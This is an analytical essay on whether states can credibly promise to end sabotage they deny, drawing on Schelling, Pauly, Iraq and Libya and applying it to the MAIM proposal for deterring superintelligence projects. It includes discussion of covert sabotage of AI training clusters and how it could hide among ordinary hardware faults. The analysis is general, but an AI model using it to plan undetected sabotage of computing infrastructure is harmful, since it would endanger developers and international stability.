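# Can a State Credibly Promise to Stop Sabotage It Never Admits?

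## Coercion, assurance and unacknowledged sabotage

States sometimes secretly damage a rival's weapons programme, industry or research and then deny it. Often they only want to slow the rival down, but they may also hope to persuade it to give the project up. Such pressure works only if the rival believes that giving in will end it. A government can announce the terms on which it will lift economic sanctions, but it cannot easily promise to stop sabotage it denies, because the promise would amount to a confession. This problem matters for artificial intelligence because a 2025 proposal would have great powers restrain one another's most ambitious AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

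Coercion means getting someone to choose a course of action by making harm depend on what they do. The coercer is the state applying the pressure, and the target is the state whose behaviour it wants to change. Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, whose chapter *The Art of Commitment* separates two kinds of coercion. Deterrence aims to keep a target from starting something. Compellence aims to make a target act, often by stopping or undoing something it has already begun.

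### Sabotage that only delays

Much sabotage is not coercion. American University's *Josh Rovner, Theory of Sabotage* (2023), a short notice of an article by Rovner, describes sabotage as "the weaponization of friction". Friction slows a project whether or not anyone knows its source. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force, which can achieve only what requires no cooperation from the victim. Sabotage meant purely for delay is brute force in this sense. The saboteur makes no demand, so the target has nothing to comply with. Nobody has any use for a promise to stop, since the saboteur would rather continue for as long as there is something left to slow down.

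But the same act can belong to both categories. Schelling says the difference lies in the intent as often as in the instrument, and that it can also depend on the observer, as in the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs were pure violence to Londoners who might panic, but Churchill's government saw them as a source of inefficiency, because they wrecked transport and made people late for work, and a few casualties were not going to change his decisions. A government whose research project keeps breaking down can likewise treat the breakdowns as routine losses or as pressure to quit. It cannot tell from the damage whether the saboteur wants to delay the project or end it. This uncertainty matters most to a target that is considering limits on its project without scrapping it. If the saboteur only ever wanted delay, it will keep slowing whatever remains, and the target will have gained nothing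 from the concession.

### The promise inside a threat

Schelling wrote that violence can coerce only if the victim expects it and it is "avoidable by accommodation". A guard who shouts "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only if the intruder also understands the implied promise not to shoot if he stops. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, illustrates the point with the fool in *King Lear*, who complains that he is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and for keeping quiet, and so says whatever he likes.

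Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, uses the term "coercive assurance" for a pledge, stated or implied, not to punish a target that complies. On his account, every case of coercion contains a threatened punishment, a demand and an assurance. Without the assurance, the other two may frighten the target but do not coerce it. He cites a senior Bush administration official who was asked, around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, what lesson Iran should draw from the war and answered, "Take a number." The official did not say what Iran could do to avoid being attacked too.

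Coercive assurance is easy to confuse with reward and with general goodwill. Pauly defines assurance as "the conditionality of the stick", and objects that lifting sanctions, which diplomats tend to count among the carrots, is the end of a punishment. An end to sabotage fits his definition well, since it gives the target nothing that it did not have before the sabotage began. Assurance also differs from the goodwill expressed in a non-aggression pact, where a state tells its neighbour that it means no harm, because a coercer does mean harm and wants the target to believe both this and that the harm will stop on certain terms.

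Pauly calls the tension between these two beliefs the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable make the assurance less so. The stronger a coercer is, the less anyone doubts that it can carry out its threat, and the less there is to restrain it once the target has given in. Sabotage seems an especially clear case, because an operation deep inside a rival's laboratory is excellent proof both that the saboteur can do damage and that it could come back. The target fears unconditional punishment, which is harm that it suffers whether or not it complies. Pauly traces this to bad faith, to several demands tied to one punishment, and to coercers who lose control of their partners or change their minds.

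Pauly thinks scholars and officials have neglected assurances because they blame failure on weak threats. The record gives his argument some support. He reports that threats by the United States have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts, which is poor for a country so clearly able to hurt others. But the figures do not show that missing assurances caused the failures. Excessive demands or bluffing could produce the same numbers, and Pauly lists both among the rival explanations.

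### Why compellence needs more assurance

Schelling explains the difference between deterrence and compellence with two cars. If I park across your path, I can wait, because you decide whether to collide. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me fast enough that only I can prevent the crash. Compellence usually requires the coercer to act first, and often to keep punishing the target *until* it acts, whereas a deterrer need only threaten to punish the target *if* it acts, and then wait.

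This changes what the coercer has to promise. A deterrer promises to keep doing nothing while the target stays behind the line, and it visibly keeps that promise every day that no shot is fired. A compeller promises to stop something it is already doing, and must also persuade the target that it will not take the concession and start again with a larger demand. In Schelling's version, the target has to believe both that moving back a mile will prevent the shooting and that it will not then face a demand for a second mile. He thought such an assurance was hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word. A state that denies its sabotage will struggle to show such a record, because it cannot cite earlier campaigns that it called off on schedule while claiming that they never took place.

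Schelling adds that the coercer must be able to stop or reverse the compellent action when the target complies, "or else there is no inducement". Sabotage meets this condition only in part. The saboteur cannot undo the damage to equipment or restore lost months, so it can offer little beyond an end to further damage. Compliance also takes time when the target must give up an activity for good. In such cases, Schelling writes, the coercer needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else the ability to resume the punishment. A saboteur that keeps the means to resume has insurance against cheating, but it also gives the target a lasting reason to doubt that the sabotage is over.

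### What the target knows

This reasoning applies only if the target knows something about what is happening to it, and secret operations vary greatly in how much they reveal. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, distinguish covert action, in which a state hides its role, from clandestine action, in which it also hides the act.

Their main example of clandestine action is Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant from around 2008. By some estimates, engineers there expected up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges to fail. The actual rate was perhaps more than 20 per cent, but the monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian officials did not know whether to suspect bad parts, bad engineering or an enemy, and they fired some of their own scientists. Sabotage does not coerce a target in this position,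 because the target perceives no threat or demand and so cannot connect its troubles to its behaviour.

Vićić and colleagues find that unnoticed sabotage can help coercion. In their formal model, the target weighs what it expects to gain from a project against a penalty, such as sanctions, that it can escape by abandoning the project. Hidden sabotage lowers the expected gain because the target thinks the failures are its own, and the sanctions may then be enough to make it give up the project. In such a case, the promise that matters is the open one to lift the sanctions. The effect weakens as the target becomes more confident that its rival can mount hidden attacks, because it then discounts its failures as the rival's doing. At the limit, the attacks bring the saboteur no benefit, but it has to continue them because stopping would make the target even bolder. The saboteur would then have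 a motive to continue that is unrelated to punishment.

A target may realise that someone is sabotaging its project but be unable to trace the sabotage to a particular state. It may well want to make the damage stop, and may even guess which of its activities provoked it, but it has nobody to bargain with because it does not know whose terms it would be accepting or whose word it would be relying on. A partial exception is that the target could in principle learn from experience that good behaviour keeps the attacks away. Vićić and colleagues describe a model by Joseph (2025) in which several states might be behind the attacks, and the target learns in a similar way that certain behaviour brings them on. Learning that good behaviour prevents attacks would take many repetitions, and a state with one large project at stake may not get them.

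Targets may not doubt for long who is responsible. *Can You Have It Both Ways?*, a study of unclaimed coercion, hypothesizes that targets tend to blame a plausible culprit with confidence even when the evidence has gaps, partly because anger makes people dismiss whatever does not fit. Third parties, being less angry, should be slower to judge. If that is right, targets assign blame for a good deal of sabotage without conclusive evidence, and they sometimes blame the wrong state. A wrongly accused state could sincerely promise to stop, and the sabotage would continue.

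That leaves sabotage that the target has traced to a state that will not admit it. The question of a credible promise properly arises in this case, so it is the main subject here. Such cases are neither rare nor paradoxical. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a discussion of a book on covert conflict by the political scientist Austin Carson, describes public denial that comes with a diplomatic "wink", where everyone knows what is going on but the perpetrator still will not say so. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, treats this arrangement as a method he calls tacit coercion, in which a state uses deniable attacks below the threshold of war to signal that an adversary should quietly adjust its behaviour. His examples include damage to undersea cables in the Baltic, which he attributes to Russia.

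Silence helps both sides because the target can comply without visibly yielding when nobody has admitted to any pressure. Schelling observed that giving in to a compellent threat looks much more like submission than refraining from something does, and that governments will resist for that reason alone. Demands made privately or left vague are less embarrassing to meet. Troitskiy similarly says that tacit coercion offers the target a way out through inconspicuous compliance.

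When a state denies its sabotage, its promise to stop is harder to convey than its threat to continue. An attack can carry a threat without words, since the target sees the damage and can infer that more may follow. The promise concerns what will not happen later, and the target has no evidence of that on the day it concedes, so the coercer must communicate it in some way. It can hardly promise in public to stop operations it denies having begun. It can do so in private, but the target must then decide how far to trust a government that is lying in public about the same matter. Bargaining is possible on these terms, but it starts from a worse position than bargaining over sanctions.

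### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal about AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang an AI entrepreneur. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They want to deter any one state from seeking dominance through AI, above all through superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a bid threatens every other state, whether it succeeds or its makers lose control of the AI. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, they argue, and a state that foresees this will not try. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers are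 already in this position, but other writers dispute this.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out the possible responses as an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, to find out what the rival is building. The second, which they liken to Stuxnet, is covert sabotage that degrades the rival's AI development. Next are overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities, which may include threats against things unrelated to AI.

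Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. They also recommend covert sabotage because some forms of it leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble. These aims are compatible as long as the threat stays general, because a state can make known that it would sabotage a dangerous project without admitting to any particular operation. They are harder to reconcile once an operation is under way. MAIM is a theory of deterrence, but its proposers also write that several projects aiming at superintelligence have already begun. Schelling noted that deterring someone from *continuing* an activity is much like compellence, because the target has to change course and the coercer may have to act first. A state that secretly sabotages a rival's AI project to make it stop is in that position, and it needs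 the rival to believe that the sabotage will end when the project does.

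## When a promise to stop changes the target's choice

To give in, a target has to think that doing so makes further harm less likely by enough to justify what it loses, but it does not have to be certain that the sabotage will end. The reduction needed depends on what the project is worth, how bad the harm is, and how likely the harm is if the target refuses.

### The condition for compliance

Pauly draws the choice as a decision tree. In the usual version, the coercer decides whether to make a threat and the target decides whether to defy it or concede. If the target defies, the coercer either punishes it or backs down. If the target concedes, there is peace and the tree ends. Pauly adds another choice after the concession, where the coercer can still punish the target or hold back. The target takes this into account before it answers the threat.

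Pauly's tree has no numbers in it, but a simple inequality follows from it. Let B be the value to the target of the activity it would give up, and C the harm that punishment does. Let p be the chance of punishment if the target defies, and q the chance if it complies, both as the target sees them. A target that defies keeps B and loses C with probability p, so it expects B − pC. A target that complies gives up B and still expects to lose qC. Complying is the better choice only if −qC is greater than B − pC, or in other words if

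(p − q)C > B.

Suppose that B is 10, C is 30 and p is 0.8. Defiance is then worth 10 − 24, or −14, and compliance is worth −30q, so compliance is better as long as q is below about 0.47. This target would give in even if it saw a four-in-ten chance of being punished anyway. Doubling the harm to 60 raises the limit on q to about 0.63. Pauly makes the same point without the arithmetic when he calls concession a gamble and says that targets will run bigger risks to escape a worse punishment. But the limit stays below p however great the harm is. If q equals p, the left side of the inequality is zero for any C, and the target has no reason to give up its project.

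The assurance dilemma appears when p and q rise together. Suppose a display of strength makes the coercer's threat more convincing, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95, but also raises q from 0.3 to 0.5. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45, so with C at 30, the pressure on the target falls from 15 to 13.5. A target whose project is worth 10 would still give in, but one whose project is worth 14 would have given in before and now defies.

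Much of the harm from sabotage falls on the disputed activity itself. For example, a project that costs 20 and would yield 30 is worth 10 to the target, but sabotage that ruins it after the money is spent does 30 of harm. If the target scraps the project, that harm cannot happen, so the target needs no promise against it. The promise matters when the target keeps something the saboteur could still attack, such as a smaller project, a civilian version, or the same staff and machines in a different use.

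The single number q also does not show when the coercer might renege. Pauly separates the fear of immediate reneging from the fear of reneging years later, and thinks the immediate one matters more. A target that expects a few years of relief may take the deal even if it doubts that the deal will last. A target that expects no relief at all has little reason to care how the coercer might behave in ten years.

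### Other reasons why coercion fails

Most explanations of failed coercion can be read as claims about a term in the inequality. The most common explanation is that the threat was too weak, either because the target thought the coercer was bluffing (p was too low) or because it thought it could live with the damage (C was too low).

Coercion can also fail because the coercer asked for too much, so that B was too high. Pauly's example is a demand for regime change, which a ruler will refuse whatever the threat, since "targets do not commit suicide for fear of death". A better promise would not help here, and the coercer would have to ask for less.

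Targets may also fear that a concession will leave them weaker or give them a reputation for yielding, which invites new demands. Czechoslovakia, for example, lost its border fortifications when it gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. In the inequality, these later harms are a loss from complying in addition to B. Pauly distinguishes them from assurance because they are later consequences of giving in, while q concerns whether the target escapes the punishment it now faces.

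A government that continues its project under sabotage may find the damage bearable, may value the project too highly to give it up, or may expect the sabotage to continue even if it stops. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because the government behaves the same way in each case. To find out whether the lack of a promise was to blame, one has to know what the government believed.

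### A survey experiment on threats and assurances

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), measured those beliefs directly. In March 2018 they presented an imaginary crisis to a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 Americans. In the scenario, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refuses, China will harass American forces in the East China Sea.

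The researchers randomly varied two facts that respondents read. One was whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. The other was whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then acted as policy advisers and judged how likely China was to act against American forces if the United States refused the demand and if it gave in. These two judgements correspond closely to p and q. Finally, respondents chose what the United States should do on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

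Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.40 points on a five-point scale but lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18, an example of the assurance dilemma. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by 0.34 points and made no measurable difference to belief in the threat. It also lowered the will to resist by 0.29 points, or about 13 per cent by Cebul and colleagues' calculation. Controlling for factors such as party, education and age changed these figures only slightly.

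Power still helped China on balance, because it made the threat more credible by a larger margin than it made the assurance less credible. But the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so p had plenty of room to rise. Cebul and colleagues suggest that where a threat is already credible, more power might add little to it while seriously weakening the assurance. A state whose laboratories someone is already sabotaging is probably in that position. It needs no further proof that the damage will continue if it refuses, and another display of the saboteur's reach would mostly show how hard the saboteur would be to get rid of.

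The experiment has limits. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the disputed islands were claimed by an ally rather than their own country. Cebul and colleagues argue that officials think further ahead and so would pay more attention to assurances. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, but they did not test officials. China's record explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in how far people believed its assurance. Respondents could also credit China with keeping its word to Vietnam only because they knew about the promise. A state that denies its sabotage may not be able to earn that kind of reputation, while its power still makes its assurances harder to believe, as the experiment found.

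Cebul and colleagues also define assurance differently from Pauly, counting a coercer's later demands as a failure of assurance along with later punishment. The political scientist Todd Sechser had argued that weak states resist strong ones to look tough and discourage future demands. Cebul and colleagues think a target resists simply because it expects more demands whatever it does. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it against Sechser's, because they did not ask respondents whether they wanted the United States to look tough.

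### Why a coercer might punish anyway

A target that complies has less reason than usual to expect a saboteur to stop merely to spare itself the burden of continuing. Bargaining theorists have often assumed that coercers stop punishing targets that comply, because punishment burdens the coercer too. That burden is lighter when nobody admits the sabotage. The operation still costs money and might be exposed, but the saboteur avoids the open diplomatic damage that each further month of sanctions or air strikes would bring.

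The simplest cause of unconditional punishment that Pauly identifies is insincerity. A coercer may be using its demands as cover for an attack it has already decided on, as Japan did when it kept its diplomats talking in Washington in 1941 after choosing war. Or it may want to make an example of the target to deter others. When Cambodia seized the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes for this reason, even after the United States had secured the crew's release. Pauly offers no separate remedy for insincerity, but he argues that his three remedies for the other causes also reassure the target about the coercer's motives, because a coercer bent on punishment would not bother with them.

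One of those causes is entangled demands. If the coercer wants several things and attaches the same punishment to all of them, the target gains nothing by conceding one. South Africa's apartheid government faced sanctions over both its racial policies and its nuclear programme, and its leaders concluded that signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not bring relief. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed a broad sanctions law against apartheid. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own punishment, so that the target can end part of the punishment by meeting one demand.

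A coercer that admits nothing can only roughly show which offence it is punishing. A sanctions law can name the offence, but a broken machine doesn't show why it was sabotaged. The saboteur could confine the damage to one kind of facility and hope the target draws the right conclusion, or explain itself in private. Either might make the demand clear enough, but neither would be as good evidence of sincerity. Pauly thinks disentangling one offence from others reassures a target partly because it uses up political capital, as when a president takes on a hostile legislature to narrow a sanctions law. If a government quietly takes a facility off a secret list, the target cannot see that the government has given up anything.

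A coercer can also lose control of its coalition. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms with the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in what is now New York, and let it march away. France's Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, did not accept the terms and attacked the retreating columns. Such spoilers can punish the target even after the coercer has promised honestly. Pauly advises coercers to keep spoilers out of the talks, buy them off, or otherwise show the target that spoilers will not decide what happens to it.

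Secrecy helps in one way, because opponents cannot wreck a negotiation they have not heard of, but it also makes it harder for the target to tell whether the coercer has kept its promise. Suppose an ally of the coercer sabotages the target a month after the deal. The coercer would truthfully deny responsibility, but it also denied the earlier attacks, so the target has no obvious way to tell that this denial is true.

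Pauly's last cause is the information that a concession reveals. A target that confesses to a secret programme may alarm the coercer so much that it asks for more or decides that no deal is possible. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls a version of this the cheater's dilemma. Pauly proposes that the coercer share what it already knows with the target, so that the target can admit that much without making things worse for itself.

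A coercer can share what it knows without admitting to sabotage, since governments often reveal that they know something without saying how. But doing so may expose the operation. The saboteur may have learned about the project through the same access it uses to damage it, and the more detail it gives, the easier that access is to find and close. Sharing knowledge may also frighten the target. Like an ordinary coercer, a saboteur that shows how much it knows is telling the target that a confession will do no further harm. But it also reveals that someone can see into the target's laboratories, and the target may well raise its estimate of q.

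### Evidence from nuclear programmes

Pauly tests his theory on attempts to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book, he notes that even coercers stronger than their targets have got their way only 36 per cent of the time. Nuclear cases look better, since 15 of the 21 attempts he counts to use sanctions or force, against 14 states in all, won some concession (71 per cent).

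The figure is generous, since Pauly counts any nuclear concession, even a temporary one such as admitting inspectors. He does not offer it as evidence for his theory. He also warns that the record probably hides the problem, because coercers that nobody trusts win no concessions and so never get the chance to break their word. His evidence comes from case studies, in which he tries to establish what leaders believed when they decided to concede or defy. The cases can show how much the promise matters, but because the target generally knew who was applying the pressure, they are only indirect evidence about a coercer that denies everything.

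### Iraq in the 1990s

The Iraqi case is unusually well documented because American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made sanctions relief conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. This worked at first. Saddam had been inclined to restart his nuclear programme, but he changed his mind, had his weapons stocks destroyed and let inspectors in.

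However, Saddam did not admit everything. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew, and Iraq destroyed many of its weapons and records in secret, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. For several years it admitted little more than the inspectors could show. In August 1991 Saddam was already complaining that he had given the Americans everything and got "not even a piece of bread" in return.

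In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan and began to talk. Iraq assumed that its secrets were out and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm he owned. The CIA concluded years later that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. But the papers showed, among other things, that Iraq had gone further in putting biological agents into bombs and missile warheads than anyone had suspected. Western governments took this as proof that Iraq was very good at hiding things, so Saddam's fear that a confession would count against him had been reasonable.

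By then Saddam saw little prospect of relief from sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". For him q had come to equal p, at least for sanctions, and inspections were a nuisance that gained him nothing. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, although Saddam thought American bombing would probably follow, as it did in December.

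The demands may have been as much of a problem as the promise. Albright had also called for a new government in Baghdad, and in October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official policy. If the United States wanted him gone, disarming would not have freed him from sanctions. Pauly accepts that excessive demands help explain Iraq's defiance from 1998 on, but thinks Saddam's circle was still discussing how to get the sanctions lifted before then.

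Pauly also reports a test that his theory fails. In November 2002 Saddam readmitted inspectors even though he had little reason to believe that doing so would save him. Iraq had no weapons left to give up and now faced invasion, so even a slight hope of avoiding war might have been enough to satisfy the inequality. But this explanation does little to support the theory, because nobody can observe p and q, and one can nearly always find values that fit after the event. The recordings are valuable because they show what Saddam thought before he knew how things would turn out.

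An earlier episode in Iraq involved actual sabotage. After a cabinet meeting in 1978, Israeli officials had orders to delay Iraq's nuclear programme by any means possible. The following year, Israeli saboteurs attacked facilities in France that had made reactor cores for Iraq, and in 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. It had made no public threat beforehand. Pauly classes this as brute force rather than a failed attempt at coercion, but Saddam believed the Israelis would use force to stop him. That belief did not make him more cautious about wanting a bomb, and after the air strike he put more money into the programme and moved it underground. He faced a highly credible threat but had been offered no terms he could accept.

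### Libya in 2003

Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. The Bush administration claimed that the invasion had frightened him into it. Pauly agrees that Qaddafi was frightened, but points out that earlier scares had not made him give in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Qaddafi took American threats more seriously, but around the same time his government paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a uranium-enrichment plant.

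All three of Pauly's remedies appear in the Libyan case. In 1998 Britain and the United States separated their demands. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two men suspected of the Lockerbie airliner bombing, while American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects the next year. When talks on weapons began in March 2003, Britain and the United States hid the talks from likely spoilers, including Israel and John Bolton, a hawkish State Department official. Qaddafi still suspected a trap. He thought the Americans would use any admission that he had a nuclear programme as grounds to attack him.

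In October 2003 American and British intelligence intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying enrichment equipment to Libya. They kept this quiet, and within days told the Libyans privately what they had found. Libya agreed to let inspectors in, but still claimed it wanted only nuclear power. In November the CIA presented the Libyans with a recording of Khan discussing the programme with the Libyan official in charge of it. In December the Libyans admitted to wanting a bomb and handed over designs for a warhead. Qaddafi's son Seif later said that the discreet handling of the ship had persuaded his father that the two governments were acting in good faith.

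Then, on 14 December, the United States announced that its soldiers had captured Saddam. Qaddafi hesitated and asked for assurances that he would not be next, which suggests that fear alone was not enough to persuade him. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told him in a half-hour telephone call that Britain and the United States would respond well if he was open about his weapons. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

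This is Pauly's best evidence that a stronger threat can increase the need for a promise. But sharing intelligence may have done more than reassure the Libyans. The ship and the recording also proved that they had been caught, and the CIA's negotiator said that in other circumstances his government might have used such information against them at the United Nations. So the same evidence may have raised p as well as lowering q. Much of what we know about Qaddafi's thinking also comes from his son and from American officials, who all had reasons to say the bargain was made in good faith. Pauly himself says there is little direct evidence of how the Libyans viewed the efforts to keep spoilers away.

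The coercers took a risk by sharing what they knew. Before the seizure, the CIA warned its informant inside Khan's network that Khan would probably suspect a mole, and the two governments went ahead although they expected to lose important sources. They could accept that loss because the pressure on Libya came from sanctions and the fear of invasion, not from those sources. A saboteur that revealed its access to a project, by contrast, might lose its means of punishment. Libya could also see for itself when the sanctions were lifted, because they were public even though the talks were secret.

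The bargain lasted eight years. Britain promised in writing in 2006 not to use force against Libya, but in 2011 Britain and the United States joined the military intervention that helped to overthrow Qaddafi. According to memoirs and interviews that Pauly collected, the 2003 deal hardly came up when President Obama and his advisers debated whether to intervene. They were worried about a massacre, and only a few junior staff mentioned what other states might conclude about giving up nuclear weapons. The officials who turned on Qaddafi were responding to a new crisis, not carrying out a plan to cheat him, and they gave little weight to a promise made by an earlier government. Blair could not have told Qaddafi in 2003 how likely this was, because he did not know himself.

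## How a target can tell that sabotage has stopped

A target can see when air raids or sanctions end, but it can't directly see when sabotage that looks like equipment failure ends, because equipment sometimes fails without interference. A target that has given in must judge from later breakdowns whether the saboteur has kept its promise, and it can start collecting this evidence only after making the concession.

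The target may mistake sabotage for an accident, as Iran's engineers did before the discovery of Stuxnet, and so feel no pressure to change course. Or it may mistake an accident for sabotage, in which case a coercer that has stopped gets no credit for stopping. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020 and Iran blamed Israel, the Israeli defence minister, Benny Gantz, replied that not every event in Iran was "necessarily related to us". A state would say this whether it had given up sabotage or had just started the fire.

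Sometimes even outsiders cannot tell which mistake the target is making. Vićić and colleagues write that only one of eight early North Korean missile tests succeeded, and that the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging them. Officials and experts still disagree about whether Washington seriously tried to do so. If it did not, there was no American sabotage for Kim to find, and an American promise to stop could not have improved his missiles.

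### How suspicion changes the reading of a failure

In the model by Vićić and colleagues, hidden sabotage makes a target under threat of sanctions underrate its own project, but less so as the target grows more suspicious. The arithmetic shows how quickly the effect fades. The target estimates its chance of success from test results, without knowing whether the coercer is a state that finds sabotage cheap, and so is carrying it out, or one that finds it too expensive. Let θ be the chance of success that the results suggest, r the probability that there is no sabotage, and 1 + γ the factor by which sabotage shrinks the results. The target then puts its chance of success at

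rθ + (1 − r)(1 + γ)θ.

It gives up the project if this chance, multiplied by the value of success, is less than the cost of the sanctions.

Suppose success is worth 10, the sanctions cost 3 and sabotage halves the apparent chance of success. A target that has never thought of sabotage gives up when the apparent chance falls below 30 per cent. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of sabotage, it gives up below 27 per cent, and real sabotage would make it abandon projects with a true chance of up to 55 per cent. If it is nine-tenths sure of sabotage, it gives up only below 16 per cent, and real sabotage would make it abandon projects with a true chance of up to 32 per cent. This is close to the 30 per cent at which an unsuspecting target gives up when there is no sabotage, so the saboteur gains almost nothing.

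Now suppose the saboteur stops, but the target is still 90 per cent sure that it hasn't. The results are accurate again, but the target thinks they understate its chances, so it persists with any project whose true chance of success is above 16 per cent. The saboteur would have done better if the target had never heard of its ability to sabotage. It could solve this problem by proving that it had given up the ability, but Vićić and colleagues point out that its best outcome is to persuade the target of this while secretly keeping the ability, so the target has good reason to discount such a claim.

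The model leaves out much of the problem of promising to stop sabotage. In it, sabotage does no physical damage, the target decides only once, and the coercer offers relief from sanctions rather than from sabotage. But it does show that suspicion makes a target less likely to make one mistake and more likely to make the other.

### Counting quiet months

A target that has complied can learn something from how often things break. Invented numbers can show how the evidence builds up. Suppose the target starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the sabotage has stopped. In any month, a serious failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening by accident alone and a 20 per cent chance if the sabotage continues.

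By Bayes's rule, the target should weigh each possibility by how likely it made what the target has just seen. A quiet month has a 98 per cent chance if the sabotage has stopped and an 80 per cent chance if it hasn't, so after one quiet month the belief that it has stopped becomes

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.55.

After a month with a failure it becomes

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.09.

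One quiet month therefore raises the target's belief that sabotage has stopped from 50 to 55 per cent, while one failure cuts it to 9 per cent. Quiet months are weak evidence because most months would be quiet even if the sabotage continued. The target needs about eleven in a row to reach 90 per cent. A target that starts at 20 per cent, perhaps because the coercer has lied about the sabotage for years, needs about eighteen.

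A failure after eleven quiet months lowers the target's confidence that sabotage has stopped to 48 per cent, slightly below where it started. A coercer that keeps its word has a one-in-five chance of at least one accident in eleven months, so it could honour the deal completely and still find the target as suspicious as on the first day. A coercer still cheating at the old rate would have about a 9 per cent chance of getting through the same eleven months without a failure.

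The calculation also assumes that a cheating coercer continues sabotage at its old pace. If it cut back so that the monthly chance of a failure fell to 5 per cent, the target would need 71 months without a failure, nearly six years, to become 90 per cent sure that the sabotage had stopped. Sabotage at that pace does less harm, so the target may be able to tolerate it, although the coercer would still be breaking its promise.

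### Faults in AI training clusters

Developers of large AI models do not have to wait months for a failure. They train a model on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, which must stay so closely synchronized that one fault can halt the whole job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites Meta's figures for training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or 7.8 a day, and hardware failures caused 78 per cent of them.

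With so many faults to count, a target could look for a change in the rate. Suppose that faults strike at random and independently, at a steady rate that the target knows. Over T days it expects 7.8T faults, with a standard deviation of √(7.8T), the usual measure of how far luck moves the total. Sabotage that adds d faults a day adds dT to the total. This excess reaches two standard deviations, a common if rather loose test for something more than luck, when

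T = 4 × 7.8 / d².

One extra fault a day therefore takes about 31 days to detect, and an extra quarter of a fault a day takes about 500. After a deal, a target would have to wait roughly as long to tell that the rate had fallen back.

More recent clusters are larger. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report from Meta that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With 100,000 GPUs, they put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. At that rate, it would take 320 days to detect one extra fault a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. On that cluster, it would take about 20 days to detect an extra quarter of a fault a day, although the formula is only rough for such small numbers. A target that scrapped its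 largest project and kept a small one would find it easier to tell whether anyone was still interfering.

Sabotage that can hide among ordinary restarts barely slows the project, even if the target must wait this long to rule it out. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes, so one extra interruption wastes less than 1 per cent of a day. To waste a tenth of the project's time, a saboteur would have to cause about 14 extra interruptions a day, and the target would notice the increase within two days. The target has more to fear from rare faults that set the project back much further than a restart does, and it would again have to count quiet weeks or months to tell whether those had stopped.

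Such faults also happen naturally. Sometimes a chip keeps running but produces wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of the 678 interruptions they list to numerical problems of this general kind. Each investigation took their engineers several hours to several days. They traced all 37 to seven host machines, so the faults were not independent. If every fault came in batches of five, the 31 days in the Llama 3 example would become about 155.

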